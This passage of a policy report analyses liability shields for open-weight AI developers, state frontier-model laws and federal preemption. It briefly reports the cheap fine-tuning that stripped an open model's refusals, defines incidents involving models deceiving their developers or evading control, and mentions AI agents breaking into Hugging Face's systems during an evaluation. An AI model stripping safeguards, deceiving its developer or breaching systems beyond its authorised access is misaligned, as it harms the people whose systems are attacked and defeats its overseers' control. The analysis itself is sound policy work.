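The third premise is the weakest, because companies choose models on price and performance, and a shield directly improves neither. It would save a developer its expected damages and legal fees, which are probably small next to the cost of training a leading model. A shield might still matter if a company had already trained a strong model and was deciding whether to publish its weights.

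The committees' main proposal, a national open-weight initiative, deals with price and performance. It would give American developers public computing power, shared facilities for evaluating models, lawful access to leading American models for training, and federal agencies as early customers. The committees also suggest a competition like the DARPA Challenge, in which the Pentagon's research agency offered prizes for self-driving vehicles. Uren supports the plan but expects OpenAI and Anthropic to lobby hard against letting other companies train on their models' outputs.

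The report makes twelve recommendations. Smalley lists a standard for recording where models come from, an AI "bill of materials" that identifies the models in a product, and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. The committees would also bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Bot Mutiny adds that the proposed federal ban includes a narrow waiver process.

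Some members of both parties want more American open models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that they were key to countering Chinese AI (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, told Rogin and Frankel that the country has "got to lead on open-source" (*Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*). Neither statement implies that developers should be immune from lawsuits.

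A better argument for a shield is that an injured American can sue Meta far more easily than the Chinese developer Moonshot, so strict liability would mainly burden American developers while people kept downloading Chinese models. This is a good reason to avoid rules much harsher than negligence, but it does little to justify protecting an American company that ignored its own test results.

*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) calls for the government to make *safer* American open-weight models a national priority. Unconditional immunity would reward developers for publishing a model whether or not it was safe. It would also favour one way of distributing AI over another. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* defends open models but warns against such favouritism.

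### How much risk an open model adds

A developer's responsibility depends partly on how much its release adds to what criminals could already do. OpenAI studied this before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate what a well-equipped attacker could achieve.

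The retrained model performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" threshold for dangerous capability in those fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss may have slightly increased the biology capabilities available, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that on most of the biology evaluations, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the larger gpt-oss model.

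The study is better evidence than a test of the model as released, because OpenAI used training tools that few attackers could match. It also shows that a developer can test a modified version of its model before publication. But OpenAI evaluated its own model, and the result applies only to that model in 2025. Attackers can keep the weights and may later find better ways to improve the model.

More capable open-weight models have appeared since. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities, according to Hedlin. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months, according to the Manhattan Institute. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that the US standards agency NIST identified a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu as the most cyber-capable open-weight model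 so far. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the committee's report, cutting the model's refusal rate from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent cost an estimated $4,400.

Comparing each release with existing models can also hide a gradual increase in risk. If ten developers each publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each can truthfully report that it added little risk, even though the combined increase is large. A court or regulator could limit this by also asking whether the model is dangerous in absolute terms, as OpenAI did with its "High" threshold.

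The blogger thezvi argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can deal with catastrophic risks while letting anyone publish any open model, whatever the government decides. This argument is persuasive for harms that no compensation could repair. For lesser harms, liability is a partial compromise because it keeps publication legal but makes careless developers pay.

Some safeguards may last longer than trained refusals. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed text related to biological threats from the training data, so the models learned little of the dangerous material. These models withstood far more hostile retraining than models with conventional safeguards, without a noticeable loss of unrelated abilities. They could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool.

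The researchers tested models with about 7 billion weights, while the largest open-weight models have nearly 3 trillion. A larger model might also infer some of the missing knowledge from the science left in its training data. Filtering is probably less suitable for preventing cyberattacks, because finding a security flaw requires much the same knowledge as fixing one. The results weaken the claim, at least for biology, that no safeguard a developer adds before release can last, but they don't show that any particular frontier model is safe to publish.

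### Who can prevent harm most cheaply

An influential principle in the economic analysis of accidents is that the law should put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Opponents of a liability shield argue that this is often the developer, because it can test a model once, whereas thousands of downstream users would have to repeat the work, often knowing less about how the model was trained.

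That argument is convincing for dangers in the model itself. If a model encourages teenagers to harm themselves, its developer can probably discover this more easily than the parents can. Filtering training data is an even clearer case, because only the developer can do it before the model learns the material. A user who wanted the same result would have to train a new model.

For other harms, someone besides the developer is better placed to act. A bank can fix security flaws in its own network, and a university that retrains a model for diagnosis can test it on patients' records. A commercial host can watch for suspicious requests. To help prevent biological weapons, suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen orders, even without knowing which model a customer used.

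Which precaution is cheapest also depends on what others will do. A developer might rely on hosts to filter requests, but hosts can't filter the requests of a criminal who runs the model at home. When only the criminal comes between the developer and the victim, the developer may be the last party that the threat of a lawsuit can influence, even if its precautions are expensive.

A general liability shield treats all these cases alike. A narrower one could protect developers from claims over other companies' poor integration or security, while leaving them responsible for testing and training decisions that only they could make. Courts already try to make this distinction under negligence law, so a statute would be worthwhile mainly if it made the distinction clearer.

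### Modifiers who cannot pay and victims without compensation

Opponents also point out that the person who modified a model may be anonymous, abroad or penniless, so shielding the original developer may leave the victim with nobody to recover damages from. This is often the case, but a developer's ability to pay is not in itself a reason to make it pay, since the same reasoning would make every large company liable for crimes committed with its products.

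The point about incentives is stronger. A modifier who doesn't expect to be found has no financial reason to be careful, so the developer's precautions matter more. The model-origin standard and bill of materials that the House committees want could help investigators trace modifications by legitimate companies, which might then take more care, but criminals would not complete the documentation.

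Many victims would get no compensation under existing law, so a liability shield would take nothing from them. Those with the most to lose are people who were physically injured and could have proved that the developer was careless. Denying them compensation is hard to justify by a general hope that more companies will publish models.

Congress could instead pay victims from a common fund, as the Price-Anderson Act does for nuclear accidents. If 1,000 developers each released a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 billion disaster, there would be one disaster on average. Collecting $1 million from each developer would cover it, though there could also be two disasters, or none.

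A flat contribution would give developers no reason to test. If the fund instead charged $500,000 for a model that had passed the $400,000 test, developers would save money by testing. This incentive could work without a lawsuit, but the fund's managers would need to judge risks that insurers already find hard to price. Congress might also have to cover small laboratories' contributions if it wanted them to keep publishing.

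### Trading antitrust protection for releases

Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer of the Manhattan Institute propose an antitrust safe harbour as a different way to get more American open models. Leading laboratories already want this protection so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation of their models. In return, they would have to publish capable, independently evaluated open-weight models on a predictable schedule. The *New Policy Memo* describes these releases as an obligation, so a company could not take the protection and keep all its models closed.

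Antitrust law prohibits competitors from making agreements that restrict competition, such as agreements to fix prices. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a bill meant to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on AI security. Lawfare has published proposals for safe harbours, on the grounds that laboratories need legal clarity before they coordinate on catastrophic risks.

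This kind of protection would help OpenAI and Anthropic share information about, for example, a network of fraudulent accounts. It would not affect tort claims, so the twenty families could still sue for negligence.

The trade could encourage careful releases while preserving victims' claims for their losses. In the earlier numerical example, a developer that had tested its model would still lose $300,000 by publishing it under strict liability. If cooperation under antitrust protection were worth $500,000 to that developer, it would instead earn $200,000 by publishing.

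Whether laboratories would accept depends on how much they value the protection. If most useful cooperation is already lawful, they would be giving up a lot for a little more legal certainty. Publishing capable weights would also make copying easier, and copying is one of the threats they want to cooperate against. The Manhattan Institute acknowledges that the released models must be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and no threat to existing companies' intellectual property. Its scholars believe that such models exist but that the range may be narrow.

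The trade offers nothing to a university or small institute that doesn't need antitrust protection. Congress would also have to decide what happens when a scheduled model fails its evaluation. If the laboratory lost its protection, the evaluator would face heavy pressure to approve the model. If the laboratory could keep its protection indefinitely without publishing anything, it might delay the work needed to make the model pass.

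Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose requiring large laboratories to release small "analog models" so that outsiders can study safety, without offering the laboratories anything in return. These models would be distilled from the laboratories' biggest private models and trained in a similar way. Small models should be less dangerous, though they are less likely to win customers from the best Chinese models. If the law required a developer to publish a model, that developer would have a much stronger claim to protection from lawsuits than one that published voluntarily.

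## What state frontier-model laws require of large developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, and none of these laws exempts open-weight models. All three require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. They do not prohibit publishing weights, and they give developers no liability shield like the one in SB 3444, a bill Illinois shelved in May 2026.

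The approach goes back to a stricter California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care over what others could do with modified copies of their models.

### How SB 1047 would have treated modified copies

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing. Its text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), barred a developer from releasing such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a "covered model derivative" would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

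Derivatives included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations. Anyone who fine-tuned a model with more than that, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on the duties. Otherwise, the original developer remained responsible. Removing most refusals from a recent Zhipu model costs an estimated $4,400, so someone who did the same to a covered model would have had no duties under the bill.

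The bill's definition of a derivative also used the $10 million figure, so a developer might have argued that cheap fine-tuning fell outside the definition. That reading would have defeated the bill's purpose, because the bill counted "removing safeguards" as a modification and required developers to explain how they tested for the risks of modification.

The bill required developers to take reasonable care, not to guarantee safety. Its shutdown requirement covered only the copies a developer controlled, and it did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. But if a model was dangerous and no available safeguard would survive retraining, the developer could not lawfully have published the weights.

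Only the state attorney general could sue for these violations, and could seek damages, punitive damages and court orders. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, the attorney general could also seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum would be $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. Contract terms that waived or shifted this liability were void, so a disclaimer in a model's licence would not have protected its developer.

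In the twenty families' case, the attorney general could have argued that the developer broke the law by publishing weights that its own tests had shown to be dangerous. The families would also have kept their negligence claims, because the bill preserved existing remedies.

Newsom warned in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, still used the threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped the duty of care. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 lost its liability provisions and that lobbying by the technology industry weakened it.

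### The three laws compared

SB 53 became the model for the other two states. It applies to "frontier developers", which have used or intend to use more than 10^26 operations to train a general-purpose model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the demanding duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

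New York's governor signed a first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a replacement on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies most of California's definitions word for word. Illinois's SB 315, which became the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in July 2026, does the same.

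| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for large developers | More than $500 million | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers, "in detail" | Large developers, from 2028 |
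| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower rules | Protection for safety staff, who can sue | None | Protection for safety staff |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
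| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; a state office for registration | Attorney general; the emergency management agency for registration |
| Can injured people sue under the law? | No; only the attorney general can seek penalties | No | No |

The published framework must cover catastrophic risk, which all three laws define as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

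A developer sets its own risk thresholds and safeguards in a written framework. The states require it to follow that framework, and a large developer that doesn't can owe a penalty, which gives companies a reason to promise little. New York counters that slightly by asking for detail about how the developer "handles" each topic, while California and Illinois ask how it "approaches" each one.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report must include a contact method, the release date, the supported languages and kinds of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it keeps the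 full version for five years.

If the developer in the twenty families' case had been large, it would have had to publish a summary of its alarming results before or at release. It could still have released the weights unless its own framework ruled that out. The summary would not have stopped the killer, but a court would consider it in a later negligence suit.

The final RAISE Act left out the audits and whistleblower rules in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). New York did create an office in its Department of Financial Services that may write further reporting rules. Large developers must register with the office, renew every two years and pay a share of its costs. Illinois has a similar system with annual renewal. In both states, the fine for failing to register is $1,000 a day, which is small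 for a company of that size.

In Illinois, the auditor checks whether the developer substantially complied with its duties on frameworks, reports and truthful statements, and assesses the developer's internal controls. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

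Illinois's duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin in 2028. The sections on transparency reports and incidents set no start date of their own, so they would apply from the law's general start, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts at 1 January 2027. Large developers would therefore have to summarise risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require, though most will already have one for California.

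The whistleblower rules are the strongest part of California's law. They protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If such an employee proves that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. These protections may be the law's most useful provision for open-weight models, because staff know about an ignored test result before the weights are published, when the company can still withhold them.

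### Whether publishing weights counts as deployment

Under all three laws, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets a third party use, change or copy the model, or combine it with other software. Posting weights on Hugging Face allows all of these, so it counts as deployment.

The definition excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, and Illinois also excludes access given mainly for research. A company could rely on this exclusion if it gave the weights to a few testing laboratories, but not if anyone could download them. New York exempts its accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI models, along with a state research consortium. California and Illinois have no such exemption, though few universities could afford the computing power for 10^26 operations.

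The laws seem to accept that companies will publish weights. A framework must cover how the developer secures its unreleased weights against theft or tampering, but nothing requires the developer to keep released weights secure.

Under the state laws, a large developer that first offers a model through its own servers and later publishes the weights might not have to tell the public anything new. The laws require a transparency report for a new or substantially modified model, and this model is arguably neither. The developer would still need to follow its framework, which must describe how it reviews risks before deciding to deploy. The federal draft by Obernolte and Trahan would close the reporting gap by treating publication of the weights as a substantial modification when publication requires a new risk assessment.

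The laws let a developer disregard the risk from information only if it is publicly accessible in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). A developer can therefore point to a textbook, but not to a rival's open-weight model that gives the same dangerous answers, although that comparison was an important part of OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss. This restriction prevents a series of developers from each using the previous release to justify its own.

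### Which open-weight developers the thresholds reach

Probably few open-weight models reach the computing threshold. A common rough estimate of training computation is six times the number of weights used per token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion weights per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold.

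OpenAI's gpt-oss also falls below the compute threshold for a frontier model. Training the larger version took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, according to its model card. Even at the chips' theoretical top speed, that is about 1.5 × 10^25 operations. OpenAI is presumably a large frontier developer because of its closed models, but the framework and reports cover only frontier models, so the company owes no state transparency report for gpt-oss.

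The open-weight developers most likely to be covered are companies that also train very large models, such as Meta, Google and OpenAI, and then only for a release that itself exceeds the computation threshold. Nvidia, Amazon and Alibaba easily exceed the revenue threshold, so their coverage depends on training computation, which developers do not always disclose. Moonshot and DeepSeek would need to exceed both thresholds to owe the full set of duties. Ai2, university groups and the thousands of people who upload modified models are almost certainly not covered.

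A well-funded startup could cross the computing threshold before it earned $500 million. It would then have to publish the short transparency report, make truthful statements about catastrophic risk, and report incidents. But the civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers, so the state would have few ways to enforce them against the startup under the same law.

Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that only a handful of models exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. These projections depend on developers continuing to use more computation. If better data and methods produce the same abilities with less computation, models could become more dangerous each year without reaching the threshold.

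The laws count the computation used in the original training run and in any later training the developer adds. They do not mention the computation that went into a stronger model whose outputs the developer copied, so a distilled model could gain abilities from the stronger model without that computation counting toward its total. They also do not count the computation users need to run a model for longer, which can improve its answers.

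The European Union's threshold for its rules on powerful general-purpose models is one-tenth as high. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta says took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, is above the European threshold and below the American one. Lowering the American threshold would cover more open-weight models but also more harmless ones, and it would not address Newsom's objection about small models trained for dangerous specialized tasks.

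California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, after considering the views of the open-source community and others, but it can't change the definitions itself.

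Under Mondaq's interpretation, the laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, wherever the company is based. New York's law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in the state, which includes a Chinese model running on a laptop in Brooklyn. But the states would struggle to collect a penalty from a company in Beijing with no American assets. As with damages suits, the rules will mostly bind developers that an American court can reach.

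### Who is responsible after a stranger's fine-tuning

If a company publishes a frontier model that took 2 × 10^26 operations, and someone else removes its safeguards with a few days of retraining, that person does not become a frontier developer. In California and New York, the term covers only a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model. Illinois words its definition a little differently but probably means the same. The person who altered the model can therefore publish the copy without a framework or transparency report, and has no duty to report incidents.

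The same applies to legitimate businesses. Anysphere built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and it would have these duties for Composer 2 only if its own share of the training exceeded the threshold.

Splitting training between companies can also leave all of them outside the laws. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds 4 × 10^25, the finished model has taken 1.2 × 10^26, but neither company has used enough to be a frontier developer under the California and New York wording. A single company that did both stages would be covered. SB 1047 handled this better for models already above its threshold, because its lower limit for fine-tuning made a developer responsible for each altered copy.

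The original developer keeps the duties that apply to its own release, but it does not have to publish a report on a version it did not make. It should probably consider retraining by others in its risk assessment, because catastrophic risk includes any foreseeable risk from deploying the model, deployment includes making the model available for modification, and people are known to remove safeguards. None of the laws requires a particular test, such as OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible. A developer that tested only the unmodified model might comply, as long as it promised nothing more in its framework.

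New York's law does not prevent a large developer from asserting that another person or factor may be responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. This provision bears directly on the dispute over downstream misuse, but it does not give immunity. An open-weight developer could blame the person who modified the model and the attacker who used it, but the court would still decide whether the developer was also at fault. The provision would not help against a penalty for failing to publish a framework, since that violation requires no harm.

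### Reporting incidents the developer cannot see

A developer must report a "critical safety incident", and the definition has four parts: unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of weights that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and a model's deception of its own developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. (Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it does not count.)

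Under the rule on unauthorised modification, an open-weight developer that tried to restrict misuse through its licence would have a wider reporting duty than one that allowed everything. An Apache 2.0 or MIT licence authorises nearly every modification, so the rule would not cover a death caused by an altered copy. If the licence forbade removing safeguards, a modification that removed them would be unauthorised, and the developer might have to report a resulting death.

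"Loss of control" is also hard to apply to a company that deliberately gave up control at release. The more sensible reading is that whoever was running the model lost control of it. If a user's agent disabled a hospital's equipment and injured patients, the incident could then be reportable, even though the model's developer had no part in running it. The developer might argue that a heavily retrained copy is no longer one of "its" frontier models, and the laws do not specify how much retraining that would take.

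None of the laws requires a developer to monitor downloaded copies, and the deadlines for reporting an incident depend on what the developer knows. California gives the developer 15 days after it discovers the incident. Illinois gives it 72 hours after it learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. New York also gives 72 hours, starting either at that point or when the developer determines that an incident has occurred.

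Suppose a terrorist uses a downloaded frontier model to make a pathogen that kills 60 people on 1 March. On 20 March investigators publish chat logs that name the model, and on 25 March the developer confirms that the logs are genuine. In New York and Illinois, the published logs are probably enough for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so the developer would have to report it by 23 March. In California the report would be due by 4 April or 9 April, depending on whether discovery means reading the logs or confirming them. If the attacker is still at large with more of the pathogen, the developer would have 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority.

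A developer could try to avoid the duty to report incidents by not looking for them. This is harder for large developers because their frameworks must describe how they identify and respond to critical incidents. For an open-weight model, that might mean a monitored address for reports, agreements with hosts and repositories, and someone who follows up news of attacks. The transparency report must give the public a way to contact the developer, and members of the public can also report incidents to the state. These routes are available to an open-weight developer, though they are slower than checking a server log.

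The definition excludes some serious events even when the developer knows about them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. Without deaths, injuries or $1 billion of damage, the break-in would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the definition describes. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cites assessments that American state laws may be ill-equipped for such events, and notes that OpenAI disclosed this one to European regulators. A comparable incident with an open-weight model could go unreported both because it did not meet the definition and because nobody told the developer.

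### What open-source developers won in California in 2026

California's lawmakers made concessions to open-source developers in 2026, though not in SB 53. The clearest concerned the Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025, which requires operating system providers to collect a user's age at account setup and pass an age range to applications. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) explains that versions of the Linux operating system may come from nonprofits, small teams or volunteers and may have no centralised user accounts. The act also seemed to cover people who had only contributed code to a larger system.

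AB 1856 fixed both problems. It limits the duties to complete consumer applications and operating systems, and it exempts anyone who distributes such software under a licence that lets recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. Newsom has signed it, according to Mondaq's *California’s 2026 Legislative Session Wraps* (2026). Colorado took a similar approach.

Slater argues that duties should match what each party knows and controls, not that open projects should escape regulation. SB 53 does fairly well by that test, since it requires developers to assess and disclose risks at release but not to supervise strangers who use their models. An exemption based on the licence would work badly for frontier models, because a company could escape every duty by releasing a model that helps people make weapons under Apache 2.0. Such a model would endanger far more people than a Linux project that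 doesn't collect users' ages.

The other dispute was over the California AI Transparency Act, which requires providers of AI systems to include features that help people identify AI-generated images, video and audio. According to La Nación's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), from August 2026 a provider that knew a licensee had altered its system to remove these features had to revoke the licence within 96 hours. From 2027, an earlier amendment bars platforms that host models from knowingly offering systems without these features.

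GitHub, the code-hosting company, joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in asking for amendments. They objected that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable, so that others can safely build on the code. In a published letter rejecting this objection, Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that defends open-source licences, accused the companies of "purposely misunderstanding" such licences and argued that none of them releases a complete generative AI system under one. The Conservancy added that the General Public License, a widely used open-source licence, already allows for laws of this kind.

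The companies have the better practical argument about weights. Revoking a licence does not delete the file. Someone who deliberately removed the identification features will probably ignore the notice, and although the state would gain a legal claim against that person, it may never find them.

SB 1000, which became law on 30 September 2026, overhauled what licensees must do, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). This may not be the change the coalition wanted. SB 1000 also removed the threshold of one million monthly users, so the act may now cover small open projects that it didn't cover before.

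### Using a breach in a negligence suit

People injured by a model cannot sue under any of the three frontier-model laws. Illinois lawmakers added an amendment to make that explicit, Schweikert reported, and New York's law has a similar clause. But all three laws preserve rights and remedies under other law, so an injured person can still sue for negligence and cite a violation of one of these laws as evidence of carelessness.

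States differ in how much weight they give a statutory violation as evidence of negligence. California's Evidence Code presumes that a defendant was careless if it broke a law, the violation caused the injury, the law was meant to prevent that kind of injury, and the victim belonged to the group the law was meant to protect. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done. In New York, breaking a state statute that sets a specific safety duty can itself establish negligence. In Illinois, breaking a safety statute is evidence of negligence that the defendant has to answer. California's frontier-model law has been in force for less than a year, and those of New York and Illinois are not yet in force, so courts have had little opportunity to apply these rules to them.

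Many plaintiffs who rely on violations of these laws will be unable to prove causation. A developer that reports an attack ten days late has broken the law, but the delay did not cause that attack, though it might have contributed to a second one. A missing summary of risk assessments would help a plaintiff only slightly more, because the plaintiff would have to show that someone would have read the summary and prevented the harm.

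A developer's breach of its own framework is much better evidence. Suppose the developer in the twenty families' case was a large one with a covered model, and its framework promised not to publish any model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Its tests showed that the model could do this, and it published the model anyway. The killer would not have had the model if the developer had kept its promise, so the families could plausibly ask for the presumption of carelessness.

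The developer would answer that the legislature wanted transparency and did not set a safety standard. SB 53's findings support both sides, since they state an intent to create more transparency but also state that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. New York's findings contain nearly the same sentence. The developer might also argue that the law concerns only disasters with more than 50 victims. This argument is weaker because the number describes the risk the developer must manage, and a pathogen that killed twenty people could have killed thousands.

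In New York, the developer could also argue that treating a violation as automatic negligence would in effect create a private right to sue, which the statute rules out. A court might accept that argument and still let the jury consider the violation as some evidence of negligence. Even without a presumption of negligence, the framework would show what precautions the developer itself considered reasonable.

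The laws may also help plaintiffs get that evidence. Frameworks and transparency reports are public, and from 2028, Illinois audit reports will describe any material deviation from the rules. The states exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but that exemption alone does not stop a court from ordering the developer to hand over its copy. SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

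A developer that obeys these laws can still be sued for negligence. The developer can cite its compliance as evidence of care, but a jury could find its framework careless, for instance because it ignored the risk that others would retrain the model. If courts treat breaking a commitment in the framework as negligence, lawyers will advise companies to commit to less, which would make the frameworks less useful.

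Most open-weight developers fall below the thresholds, so they have no statutory duty to breach. A plaintiff could still cite the large companies' published frameworks as evidence of what careful developers do. A small laboratory would reply that it has neither their budget nor their models, and that should usually be a good answer if its model shows no sign of dangerous abilities.

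## How a federal shield would sit beside the state laws

A federal law could shield an open-weight developer from state frontier-model laws, from damages suits under state law, or both. If Congress overrode only the frontier-model laws, a large developer would no longer have to publish a safety framework under California law. The victims of an attack could still sue it, though they might not be able to cite a breach of those laws as evidence. If Congress blocked only the lawsuits, the developer would still have to publish the framework, but the victims could not recover damages from it. H.R. 10152, the bill to promote American open models, appears to do neither.

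Large and small developers need different things from Congress. The frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois don't apply to a university or a start-up with a small model, so overriding those laws would help neither. Both would benefit only from protection against lawsuits, while a company like Meta could benefit from either kind of relief. Most federal proposals to override state law since 2025 have targeted state regulation, so they offer little to the developers with the most reason to fear a lawsuit.

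### The 2025 moratorium and the executive order

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the moratorium would have overridden every state AI law except generally applicable ones and replaced them with essentially nothing. Negligence law is generally applicable, so people injured by AI could probably still have sued under it.

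President Trump's executive order of December 2025 tried to discourage state laws by other means, including a threat to withhold federal broadband money. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that this pressure helped persuade Virginia lawmakers to hold back, but that state AI legislation kept growing. The Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline to list the state laws it considered onerous. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that in March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn presented her draft bill as a way to write the order into law, while House Democrats introduced a bill to protect the states' power to regulate AI.

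### Section 121 of the Great American AI Act

The June 2026 U.S. House discussion draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan is narrower than the moratorium. Section 121 would stop states from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". A savings clause would preserve generally applicable laws, state common-law remedies, and rules on what happens when a model is deployed or afterward. The restriction would last three years unless Congress renewed it.

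Section 121 would remove state duties but keep lawsuits under state law. The twenty families in the pathogen example could sue as they can now. Because the savings clause names common-law remedies, a court could not easily read the override as an implicit ban on lawsuits, the way the Supreme Court read the word "requirements" in *Riegel*.

A developer could still argue that the clause, which protects remedies "existing under the common law", excludes duties that courts recognise later, such as a new duty covering fraud by AI agents. That reading is strained, since judges have always developed the common law case by case. A stronger argument is that the clause limits only section 121. If the Commerce Department wrote detailed risk standards under another section, a developer could argue that a jury's verdict conflicted with them, as a carmaker successfully did over airbags in 2000.

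It is less clear which state laws the section would override. Bullock notes that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have no direct precedent. He expects them to consider a state law's effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court rejected a California ban on selling certain pig meat because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which federal law did not let the state do.

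DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the section could override all three frontier-model laws. Bullock thinks it would override many other state laws too. His list of those it would almost certainly override includes a Texas ban on developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material, and California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Trahan's office also named AB 2013, along with parts of California's law on labelling AI-generated content.

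AB 2013 has no computing threshold, so the draft would give even small open-weight developers some regulatory relief. It would also remove one of the few legal duties to disclose information about training data, which most open-weight releases leave out.

For small developers, the draft puts little in place of the state laws it overrides. The override covers any AI model, but the draft's transparency rules apply only to companies that have trained a frontier model and have more than $50 million in revenue. If a start-up with $40 million in revenue published the weights of a frontier model, the state laws would require at least a short transparency report. Under the draft, it would not have to produce one for either level of government.

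### Publishing weights and the end of "development"

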